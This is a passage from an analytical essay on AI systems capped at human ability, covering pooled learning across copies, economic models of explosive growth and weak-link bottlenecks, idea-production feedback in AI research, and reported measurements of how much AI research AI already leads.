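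Ten specialists are far fewer than 1,000 jobs, but with present methods an operator could sort the jobs into about a dozen fields, train one specialist on the records from each, distil the specialists into a generalist every few months and use written notes for anything more recent. Each part works today at some scale, though none of these experiments combined them. The result would fall well short of Patel's perfect transfer, but the copies would gain 1,000 job-years of experience a year, so much of it could be lost and the system would still learn a lot.

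### Whether a pooled model is still capped

Suppose pooling worked and every copy held 1,000 careers of experience. Each copy would then be able to do the work of 1,000 professions, even though none had learned more from an hour of work than a person could.

A copy with pooled knowledge can stay within a cap on how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, yet exceed a cap on how much it knows, whatever the source of that knowledge. The cap here applies to what a copy can do, so it has to cover accumulated knowledge as well as learning ability.

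Limiting each pool to one profession would not keep the copies at human level. Suppose a doctor sees 100,000 patients in a career. Only about one doctor in ten would ever see a condition that affects one patient in a million. A copy that had learned from 1,000 medical careers would have seen about 100 cases, so its diagnoses could be better than any doctor's even if its reasoning was no better.

A developer could limit how much experience each copy learns from, say to 40 job-years. If all 1,000 copies pooled everything, they would reach the limit in 15 days. Copies in pools of ten would take four years to reach it, but each would learn from only nine others instead of 999. The developer would also have to start with an unusual model, because chatbots, as Hinton points out, have already learned thousands of times more than any one person.

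Written notes are easier to keep within such a budget. An operator can count them, restrict who reads them and delete them, and a human worker could in principle consult them too. Knowledge distilled into the weights is much harder to find or remove. Developers of capped systems therefore have a reason to prefer notes, even though the best results on combining skills come from changing the weights.

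### Local knowledge and slow experience

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because so much of it concerns particular places and moments or is hard to put into words. The same objection applies to a central model. For example, a café manager knows which regulars will complain about a new menu, but may not be able to explain how they know.

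Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI makes more of this knowledge transferable. It can digitize old records, learn unspoken skills from data on experts at work, and find patterns that no person on the spot would notice. In their economic model, local managers should control the assets as long as their knowledge can't be transferred. Once it can, and the branches depend on one another enough, central control produces more. They mention Walmart, where headquarters can now learn from sales data some of what only a shopkeeper once knew. Walmart is a good example for purchases, which leave a record, but a less convincing one for the café manager's judgement of people, most of which nobody records.

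However, an operator can log everything the working copies read and write. The copies can also learn from examples without putting the lesson into words, which matters because, as Pathways AI notes, even careful interviews with experts fail to extract most tacit knowledge. Some local knowledge isn't worth pooling. For example, what one café's regulars like is of little use to a café in another town.

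Ownership is probably a bigger obstacle. Firms have good reason to keep valuable records from a model that their competitors also use. According to Pathways AI, most large companies did not use Anthropic's Fable, although it was much more capable than the models they had, because Anthropic would retain their data for 30 days. A thousand copies inside one company could therefore pool far more of what they learn than a thousand hired out to different companies.

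Tom Reed raises a different objection in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that skill takes practice, and that for most work the practice has to happen in the real world, at the world's pace. The internet has many descriptions of negotiations but very few records that a model could practise on. Reed also doubts that simulations can supply this practice, because customers and rivals reveal what they want only when they respond to a real offer.

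Reed argues against the idea of an AI that improves itself in a data centre, cut off from the economy. Copies employed in 1,000 jobs would get the experience that Reed says is missing, and they would get it in parallel. But his argument does limit what their speed can add. The example workforce does 42,000 years of full-time work in a year, or about 1,050 careers. If the jobs supply new situations only at their ordinary pace, it gains just 1,000 job-years of experience in that year, or 25 careers, and would take forty years to gain 1,000 careers of experience.

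Running more copies doesn't shorten the wait for slow feedback, either. Composer can go through as many as 1,750 rounds of trial and correction in a year because users react within an hour or so. A job that takes a month to show results allows at most twelve rounds a year, however many copies work on it. A thousand copies could try a thousand treatments for a chronic illness at once, but they would still have to wait ten years to learn the ten-year outcomes.

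## Economic growth when AI can do human work

For economic growth, the price of an extra AI worker may matter more than how clever it is. In several standard models, growth becomes explosive (world output rises by more than about 30% a year) once machines can replace human workers, even if no machine is better than a person at anything. The 1,000 copies in the example are too few to cause this, because they do as much work as 42,000 people, about 0.02% of the American workforce. The argument applies when firms can keep adding such workers by the million.

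### Growth with a fixed number of people

Economists often describe production with the equation

Y = A × L^α × K^(1 − α)

Here Y is a year's output, L is the number of workers and K is the value of capital, such as machines and buildings. A stands for the level of technology, which stays constant in this model, and α is the share of income that goes to labour, about 0.7.

In 2019 the United States produced about $20 trillion with 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. With ten times the capital and the same workers, output would only double to $40 trillion, because it scales with capital to the power of 0.3, and 10^0.3 is about 2. Each dollar of capital would produce 6 cents of output a year instead of 29. If Americans saved a fifth of their output, they could invest $8 trillion a year, but they would need $35 trillion just to replace the capital that wears out at a typical rate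 of 5% a year. So the economy would stop growing long before it had that much capital.

Doubling both workers and capital doubles output (2^0.7 × 2^0.3 = 2), so returns don't fall if the two grow together. But firms can't build workers, and in the model this is the only thing that stops investment from sustaining growth by itself.

### Growth when firms can build workers

Now suppose that a machine can do everything an average worker does and costs c dollars. People save a share s of output, and a fraction f of the savings goes into machine workers. Each year the economy then adds

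new machine workers = s × f × Y ÷ c

new capital = s × (1 − f) × Y

Growth is fastest when f equals α, so 70 cents of each invested dollar buys machine workers. Once these greatly outnumber people, the growth rate settles at

growth = s × A × α^α × (1 − α)^(1 − α) × c^(−α) − δ

where δ is the share of machine workers and capital that wears out each year. Nothing on the right-hand side changes as the economy gets bigger, so growth continues at the same rate. Superhuman ability doesn't appear in the equation. Speed and long hours matter only through the price: a copy that does the work of 42 people can cost 42 times as much as a machine that does the work of one, and growth will be the same.

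*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the values in this model. A is about 2,337, based on American data for 2019. The estimate for c is $15,000, based on the price of computing and the assumption that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Each dollar invested in machine workers and capital would then yield about $1.51 of output a year. If people save a fifth of that output and nothing wears out, the economy grows by 30% a year. The return is high because American workers earned about $78,000 on average in this model, so a $15,000 replacement would at first pay for itself in ten weeks.

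However, the $15,000 is the cost of a year's computing, while the equation requires the price of a worker that lasts. On their assumptions, an H100 chip and three years of electricity cost $60,000 and could run 1.6 brains, which is $37,500 per brain. The 4.2-fold gain from working nonstop lowers the price per equivalent worker to about $9,000. Growth before wear is then 44%. If chips last three years and other capital loses 5% a year, wear subtracts about 25 percentage points, leaving 19%. At half the price, growth would be 46%. The model therefore gives explosive growth at some plausible prices but not others.

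Growth in the model also comes only from producing more of the same goods. With a fixed human population and no new products, 30% annual growth would mean about 14 times as much per person after ten years, and people might not want 14 times as much of what they already buy. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this makes explosive growth harder to reach without new technology. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would increase output many times over without any new goods.

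### The case for explosive growth and nine objections to it

The economist Robin Hanson modelled machine workers in 2001 and found that growth could rise from 4.3% a year to around 40%. Davidson (2021) made the first full case that AI could cause explosive growth, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson notes that annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few centuries to rise from 0.3% to 3%. More output had supported more people, who produced more output and more ideas. In the late nineteenth century, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. That broke the link between output and population, and growth in the leading economies settled at about 2% per person. Machines that replace labour would restore the link by letting an economy turn output into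 workers again.

Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. Growth of 30% is far above anything on record, and a few tasks that nobody can automate might hold back the rest. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, experts expected average growth of 2.1% per person until 2100, though the survey did not mention AI. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI.

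Erdil and Besiroglu judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth if AI could do most or all human work.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The economic and military gains are too large for every country to forgo for decades | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold, and built-up land more than sixtyfold | 10–33% |
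| Automation is slow | Much of the gain comes with the last tasks, so growth would be fastest near the end | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to use widely | Output could still rise greatly with some tasks left to people | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | Past national accounts show no steady bias | 10–33% |
| New ideas get harder to find | Extra machine workers raise output even without new ideas | 1–10% |
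| People prefer human services | Output could rise eightfold even if people kept a quarter of all tasks | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them let firms build more workers | 1–10% |
| Physics sets limits | The economy is still very far from them | 1–10% |

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeded would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is higher, at 33% to 66% ("about as likely as not"), because they argue that the objections tend to fail together. If large numbers of human-level minds turn out to be good at getting round obstacles, they will probably get round several of these. That is reasonable, but all of these figures are judgements rather than measurements. The objections about regulation, slow automation, unreliable AI and human services are also based on the same concern, that the work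 left to people will limit the value of the work machines do.

### How weak links limit output

Weak links are tasks that are essential and hard to replace, so that the slowest of them limits total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, base their model on them. In its simplest form, the amounts produced of n tasks, Y₁ to Yₙ, combine as

Y = (Y₁^r + Y₂^r + … + Yₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

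The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, r is negative and every task is essential. With σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the equation for two tasks becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. Ten units of each task give an output of 5. If a machine supplied an infinite amount of the first task, output would rise only to 10.

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, the low end of estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which run from about 0.3 to nearly 0.9. They argue that σ should be lower than these estimates because the estimates also capture firms automating new tasks. The history of computers supports a value below one. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should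 have risen.

If a machine did a group of tasks with infinite productivity, and everything else stayed the same, output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − v))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where v is the group's share of total costs. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With σ = 0.5, infinite software would make the country 2% richer, and with σ = 0.3 less than 1% richer.

This calculation keeps everybody in their old jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar production function but let workers and capital move to the tasks that remain, which makes an enormous difference. With σ = 0.3 and tasks that all cost the same at the start, the two approaches give:

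| Share of tasks done by infinitely productive machines | Output if nobody moves | Output if everything moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

A 72-fold rise over 16 years would average slightly more than 30% a year. So growth could be explosive for a while even if people had to keep 5% of tasks forever, provided that they could all do the remaining work. That is a strong assumption, because a displaced accountant may not be a good electrician. Machines' productivity would also be limited. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do on each task, output could rise at most tenfold.

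### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti used American data since 1950 to test how much weak links matter. They looked at total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They found that it would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had not taken over any more tasks.

Machines have improved faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year across private business. If automation had stopped in 1950, the tasks that machines already did would have become very cheap. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42%, and further improvements to the machines would have added little to growth. The economy grew because firms kept moving tasks from people to machines.

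The finding depends on knowing which tasks firms had automated and when, but no record of this exists. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. Its estimates put automation at about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti rightly call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, leaving little of the finding. The finding is less sensitive to σ, since the loss is at least 57% even when σ is 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation, though it may use a different measure.

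They then simulated the future in two ways. In both, unlike in the model of machine workers above, technology advances and automation speeds up research.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at 2%. Whether machines can eventually do every task hardly affects growth over the next 75 years, because the economy is still far from running out of tasks to automate.

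In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060, so the equations stop describing a possible economy at about that date. If people must always do 3% of tasks, incomes never become infinite, and growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. The simulation also begins with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual rate.

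### Replies to the weak-links argument

Critics object that Jones and Tonetti infer the speed of future automation from decades when machines could learn only one job at a time. The economist Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that a growth economist would have recognized every part of the model ten years ago. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that investment can increase, which would bring the model closer to the one with machine workers. In the revised model, firms would also aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model a new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

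The blogger Bayesian Investor makes a similar objection to a later version of the paper, whose fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040. The paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of work. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, the exact value of σ hardly matters, because it measures how much the remaining human tasks hold back the economy, and growth will soon stop depending on those tasks.

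In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes if machines can do every task, because labour stops being a constraint. So the machine-worker model and the weak-links model give the same result for an economy with no human bottlenecks, and the dispute is about how soon, if ever, the last bottlenecks disappear. The slow first simulation seems too pessimistic about office work. AI models in 2026 already design experiments and write most of the code at some AI companies, and neither was part of the pattern up to 2023. But fast progress in one group of tasks is worth little by itself, as in the infinite-software example.

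Whether a task is a weak link also depends on what the machine can do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because a person must still decide which matrix to invert. An AI as capable as a first-rate human could presumably make that decision. Human-level AI would therefore remove many of the bottlenecks that limited earlier computers, but not those that involve physical work.

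### Mental work and physical work

Jones separates mental tasks, which AI could do by itself, from physical tasks, which also need advanced robots. Jones and Tonetti guess that mental work earns half of all wages, or about a third of American income. Their formula implies that infinitely productive AI in all mental work would raise output by about 19% (the paper gives 18%), assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3.

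That again leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the physical workforce would double and, by the same formula, output would rise by 48%. Spread over ten years, this would add about 4 points a year to growth, roughly tripling the usual American rate, and then the effect would end. A country that achieved this ten years before its rivals would gain a large advantage, but the growth would not be explosive.

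In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) offers a way to tell which of the remaining tasks matter for growth. Work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without limit unless the amount of that work grows too, or its value rises without limit. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary, so people could keep doing them without holding back growth. Most of the paper's examples of bottlenecks combine mental and physical work.

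| Bottleneck | What a capped mind could do without robots | What would still need hands or suitable machines |
|---|---|---|
| Food and shelter | Plan crops, design buildings | Harvest, build |
| Energy | Design power stations, balance the grid | Build and repair them |
| Infrastructure | Find faults in sensor data, schedule repairs | Replace pipes and cables |
| Science | Form theories, design experiments, analyse results | Run most experiments |
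| Deliveries | Plan routes, manage stock | Load and move goods |
| Security | Analyse intelligence, guard computer networks | Patrol, make arrests |

A capped AI without robots therefore can't fully automate any of these, though it could make the physical half more productive. It could operate machines that computers already control, including many in factories and on farms. It could also guide people through unfamiliar tasks. A novice with a camera and an earpiece might replace a pump by following an expert AI's instructions, so the economy would need far fewer skilled technicians, though just as many people to do the physical work. The AI could also help design better robots, since human engineers already do this. The cap itself does not rule out automating physical work, because people of ordinary ability do that work now.

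Restrepo's main results assume that computers can control whatever equipment a job requires. All bottleneck work is then eventually automated, and with fixed technology, output grows at the same rate as the supply of computing power. If computing power grew by 10% a year, so would the economy, however capable the AI was. In the machine-worker model, growth is limited instead by the share of output that people save and the price of each new machine worker.

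Robots raise that price. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000, from a 2015 source, for an industrial robot that does jobs such as spot welding. A robot that never stopped would do the work of 4.2 people, so it would cost about $24,000 per equivalent worker. If every machine worker needed $24,000 of robotics as well as $9,000 of computing, growth before wear would fall from 44% to about 17%. A welding robot can't do most physical jobs, and a more versatile one might cost more at first and much less after years of mass production. Many workers would need no robot, so the true figure would lie between 17% and 44%.

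Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, note that materials such as rare earths could hold back an economy even if machines did all the work. They also cite research on tasks that computer vision could already perform, estimating that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they show that unlimited growth may not require machines to do everything. Machines need only do a set of tasks that can expand indefinitely without the remaining tasks holding it back. That set would probably have to include laying cable, but it would not have to include playing football.

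## Faster invention with human-level AI researchers

The machine workers in the last section could make an economy much larger without inventing anything. Research is different because people can reuse an idea without limit. If one of the 1,000 copies in the example found a way to run AI models with half the computing power, all the others could use the method immediately, as could any copies added later.

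### The idea-production equation

Economists usually describe research with the equation

yearly increase in A = θ × S^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because some of them repeat each other's work.

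The exponent φ measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an example from AI research. Developers improved their models by removing duplicated text from the training data, but they could make that discovery only once.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

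growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(φ − 1)

With a fixed number of researchers and φ below 1, growth slows as technology advances. If the 1,000 copies, which do the work of 42,000 people, join a field with 4,200 researchers, effort rises 11-fold. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.6 (values chosen for illustration), progress becomes 3.3 times as fast at first, then slows, returning to its old rate once the technology has improved 20-fold. In most fields the copies would cause no further speedup, because advances such as better cancer drugs don't produce more researchers.

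### When better software produces more researchers

More efficient AI software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. If the number of copies rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1). When λ + φ is more than 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and growth explodes. Growth is steady when the sum is 1 and slows when it is less than 1.

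Let e be the excess, λ + φ − 1, and let g be the initial growth rate. If A starts at 1, then after t years

A = (1 − e × g × t)^(−1/e)

This becomes infinite at t = 1 ÷ (e × g). With an excess of 0.1 and initial growth of 100% a year, that happens after 10 years. (The rate is continuous, so growth of 100% multiplies A by about 2.7 in a year.)

| Years | A if the excess is 0.1 | Growth rate | A if the excess is −0.1 | Growth rate |
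|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 35 | 143% | 14 | 77% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 200% | 58 | 67% |
| 9 | 10 billion | 1,000% | 613 | 53% |
| 10 | Infinite | Infinite | 1,024 | 50% |

Something the equation leaves out, such as the amount of computation a mind needs, would slow progress long before year 10, so nothing would actually become infinite. The divergence means only that growth keeps accelerating until such a limit stops it. The date is very sensitive to the excess, since the same calculation gives 100 years for an excess of 0.01 and two years for 0.5.

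Progress can be fast even below the threshold. With an excess of −0.1, technology still improves a thousandfold in ten years, and after three years it is less than a factor of three behind the explosive case. For planning over the next few years, the initial growth rate probably matters more than whether growth would eventually explode.

Historical data can test the condition. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that

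growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

This ratio, the return to research, exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli's newer estimate of this return for AI software efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves also differ by a factor of about ten.

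### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Assuming a fixed stock of chips is reasonable for a year or so, but over longer periods a growing economy can buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models several kinds of research at once. In the model, better software and chips speed up research in every sector, and higher output pays for more AI workers. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

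A simplified version with one sector shows how the loops add up. Let α be labour's share of income, f the share of tasks that AI has taken over, and R the return to research. Increasing the stock of machines (including AI) by 1% raises output directly by 1 − α(1 − f) percent. It also adds f percent to research effort, which eventually raises output by another f × R percent. If the two add up to more than 1%, the extra output more than pays for the next 1% of machines. The condition is therefore

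f × R > α × (1 − f)

With α at 0.7, AI would have to take over more than 41% of tasks if R is 1, but 12% would be enough if R is 5.

The full model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, also uses labour's share of income, the share of tasks automated and the returns to research in each technology sector, which come from published estimates. In this model, the threshold for explosive growth is only 13% if AI automates an equal share of tasks everywhere, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. The threshold is low partly because research on computer hardware has had unusually high returns. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

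In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the same kind of divergence as in the table, within six years. An economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach one.

The 13% and the six years both rest on the convenient assumption that enough of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. Without it, bottlenecks make each extra AI worker add less than the one before. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. That reply is sound, but it makes the result depend on the speed of automation, which is what people who expect bottlenecks to last dispute. The six years are therefore better read as an estimate for a world without bottlenecks than as a forecast.

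### How many researchers can work at once

In all of these models, a large enough research staff can make progress arbitrarily fast. Even with λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make discoveries a thousand times as fast. The economist Phil Trammell considers this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines a team trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the team, they wouldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

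Trammell therefore adds parallelization technology, meaning whatever allows researchers to divide up work, carry it out at the same time and combine the results. For the factory, this might be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. For AI research, Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. The research effort that counts is then

effective effort = the smaller of (researchers available, researchers that current methods can use)

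Trammell thinks the number of researchers has usually limited invention more than methods have, because methods improved quickly enough. Automation could reverse this by adding researchers much faster than any laboratory has had to absorb them.

What happens next depends on how fast the methods improve. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.6, so that the excess is again 0.1, and that growth starts at 100% a year. Each 1% improvement in software lets the chips run 1% more researchers. If current methods are already at their limit, Trammell's three cases look like this:

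| Extra researchers that the methods can use after each 1% improvement in software | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% or more | The usual explosion, with divergence after 10 years |
| 0.9% | A slower explosion, with divergence after 20 years |
| 0.8% | Steady growth of 100% a year, with no explosion |

In this example, a fairly small shortfall in the methods prevents the explosion. An explosion therefore still requires software to improve faster than research effort, but that is no longer enough. Forecasters would also need to know how quickly parallelization technology improves, which Trammell says hardly anybody has studied.

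Trammell argues that AI research can't use unlimited numbers of researchers, partly because experiments have serial depth, meaning that each step of a training run needs the result of the step before. Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, but only faster chips or better methods would shorten each one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit when a laboratory does research very quickly. A laboratory could avoid some of this waiting by looking for improvements that need no new training run, such as better software for running an existing model.

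The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. The 16 copies that overwrote one another's changes to a compiler already had this problem. Trammell agrees that identical copies may be much easier to coordinate than people, but expects this to produce a large one-time increase in the number of researchers a laboratory can use. Further increases would again depend on better methods.

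Trammell's objection seems right about the long run. No laboratory can use an infinite number of researchers, so an equation that requires infinitely many must fail at some point. The objection is weaker against a large but temporary acceleration, because nobody knows how high the limit is. A laboratory that could use ten times as many researchers would move much faster. Trammell still expects automating research to produce a technological explosion, and argues only that the usual evidence is not enough to show that it will happen or when.

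### More researchers or abler ones

A cap on ability doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because AI research can still produce more researchers even if it can't produce more capable ones. In the basic equation, if better software doubles the number of copies a chip can run, S doubles even though each copy is no more capable than before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise finds that there is no particular level of ability at which feedback must become self-amplifying.

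The results of Davidson and colleagues don't require superhuman researchers either. They depend on AI taking over tasks that people do now, and a capped system could in principle do those tasks too. They include hardware research, where automation has the largest effect.

Tadepalli separates the two channels most clearly, splitting AI progress into efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's original GPT models, as the basic equation implies.

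If AI can do a share a of the tasks and chips are unlimited, people move to the remaining tasks and research is at most

(1 ÷ (1 − a))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

times what people could do alone, where σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. An AI that could do half of all research tasks would then multiply research by at most 6, and one that could do 90% by about 370. Efficiency can't raise this maximum. Capability can't help much without efficiency either, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion with fixed chips needs fast enough progress in both, and Tadepalli's simulations produce one in 49% of cases.

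How much a cap matters in this model depends on whose ability sets it. A system capped at the level of a trained professional might never be able to choose a research direction or recognize a surprising result. The share a would then stop rising, research would reach its maximum, and no amount of efficiency would produce an explosion. If the cap were instead the level of the best living researchers, the system could do every task in AI research that people do, so there would be no maximum and an explosion would depend only on efficiency. An explosion in Tadepalli's simulations requires both that there be no maximum and that efficiency improve fast enough, so at least 49% of the simulations must meet the efficiency condition. Tadepalli measures efficiency on a fixed set of tasks, which suits a system whose ability doesn't change.

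But efficiency at a fixed level of ability can't improve forever, because a first-rate mind must need some minimum amount of computation. Nobody knows this minimum, but suppose it is a thousandth of what such a mind needs today. In the example with an excess of 0.1, software would reach it after about five years, when the growth rate had only doubled. The explosion would end there unless better chips kept it going. By then, the chips that once ran 1,000 copies could run a million, which would do as much work as 42 million people. Under a cap, even an explosive feedback loop in software produces a very large workforce and then stops, whereas an uncapped developer could go on to build more capable researchers.

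A cap would also slow research somewhat before that point. Trammell notes that automation could speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of copies, such as each copy developing better judgement about what to study, often called research taste. A capped system could improve its taste only up to the level of the chosen human. Better taste would be especially useful when limits on parallelization hold research back, because a team that chooses better experiments needs fewer rounds of them. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A cap limits both the share of tasks and the part of productivity that comes from better ideas.

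The other ways Trammell describes of speeding up research would still be available if AI were capped at human ability. For example, AI researchers won't leave to found a competitor. On shared errors, Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together, but expects developers to learn to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Developers could do that without making any copy more capable than a person.

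### How much AI research AI already leads

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of how much AI research AI systems do. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much of this work AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including staff messages, and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

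According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led about 26% of the work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

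Anthropic's 26% is not comparable with the 13% threshold of Davidson and colleagues, which applies to every sector of the economy and counts tasks that AI has taken over. Anthropic's figure covers one company and includes work that people still supervise. Claude models also supplied the ratings, which could be too generous or too strict.

Separate evidence suggests that AI is getting better at directing research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

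METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating whether all this makes progress faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

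Taken at face value, the two figures imply that progress would have been about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, so AI made it about 1.6 times as fast. That is a modest gain for so many agents. Working nonstop at human speed, 30,000 agents would do as much as 126,000 full-time people, or three times the workforce in the example. If each agent did as much as one researcher, a gain of 1.6 would put λ below 0.2, implying an enormous amount of duplicated effort. Most agents probably did far less than a researcher, since people still led or shared most of the work. The comparison is also rough because METR's figure covers a whole year, and Claude led very little of the research for the first part of it.

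METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors with little human help, less than a year away.

That extrapolation assumes that each new model is more capable than the last, as Anthropic's have been. A capped programme would lose this source of acceleration. METR's measure of progress also measures ability, so under a cap it would stop rising at the ceiling, however fast the researchers worked. Forecasting a capped programme's progress would require knowing how quickly AI researchers of fixed ability can make themselves cheaper to run, and the published figures don't separate this from the effect of more capable models.

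Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much more progress the larger groups make in a fixed period. If every group used the same model, the results would also show how much adding agents can speed up progress without improving the model.

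## Strategic tasks a capped system would have to do

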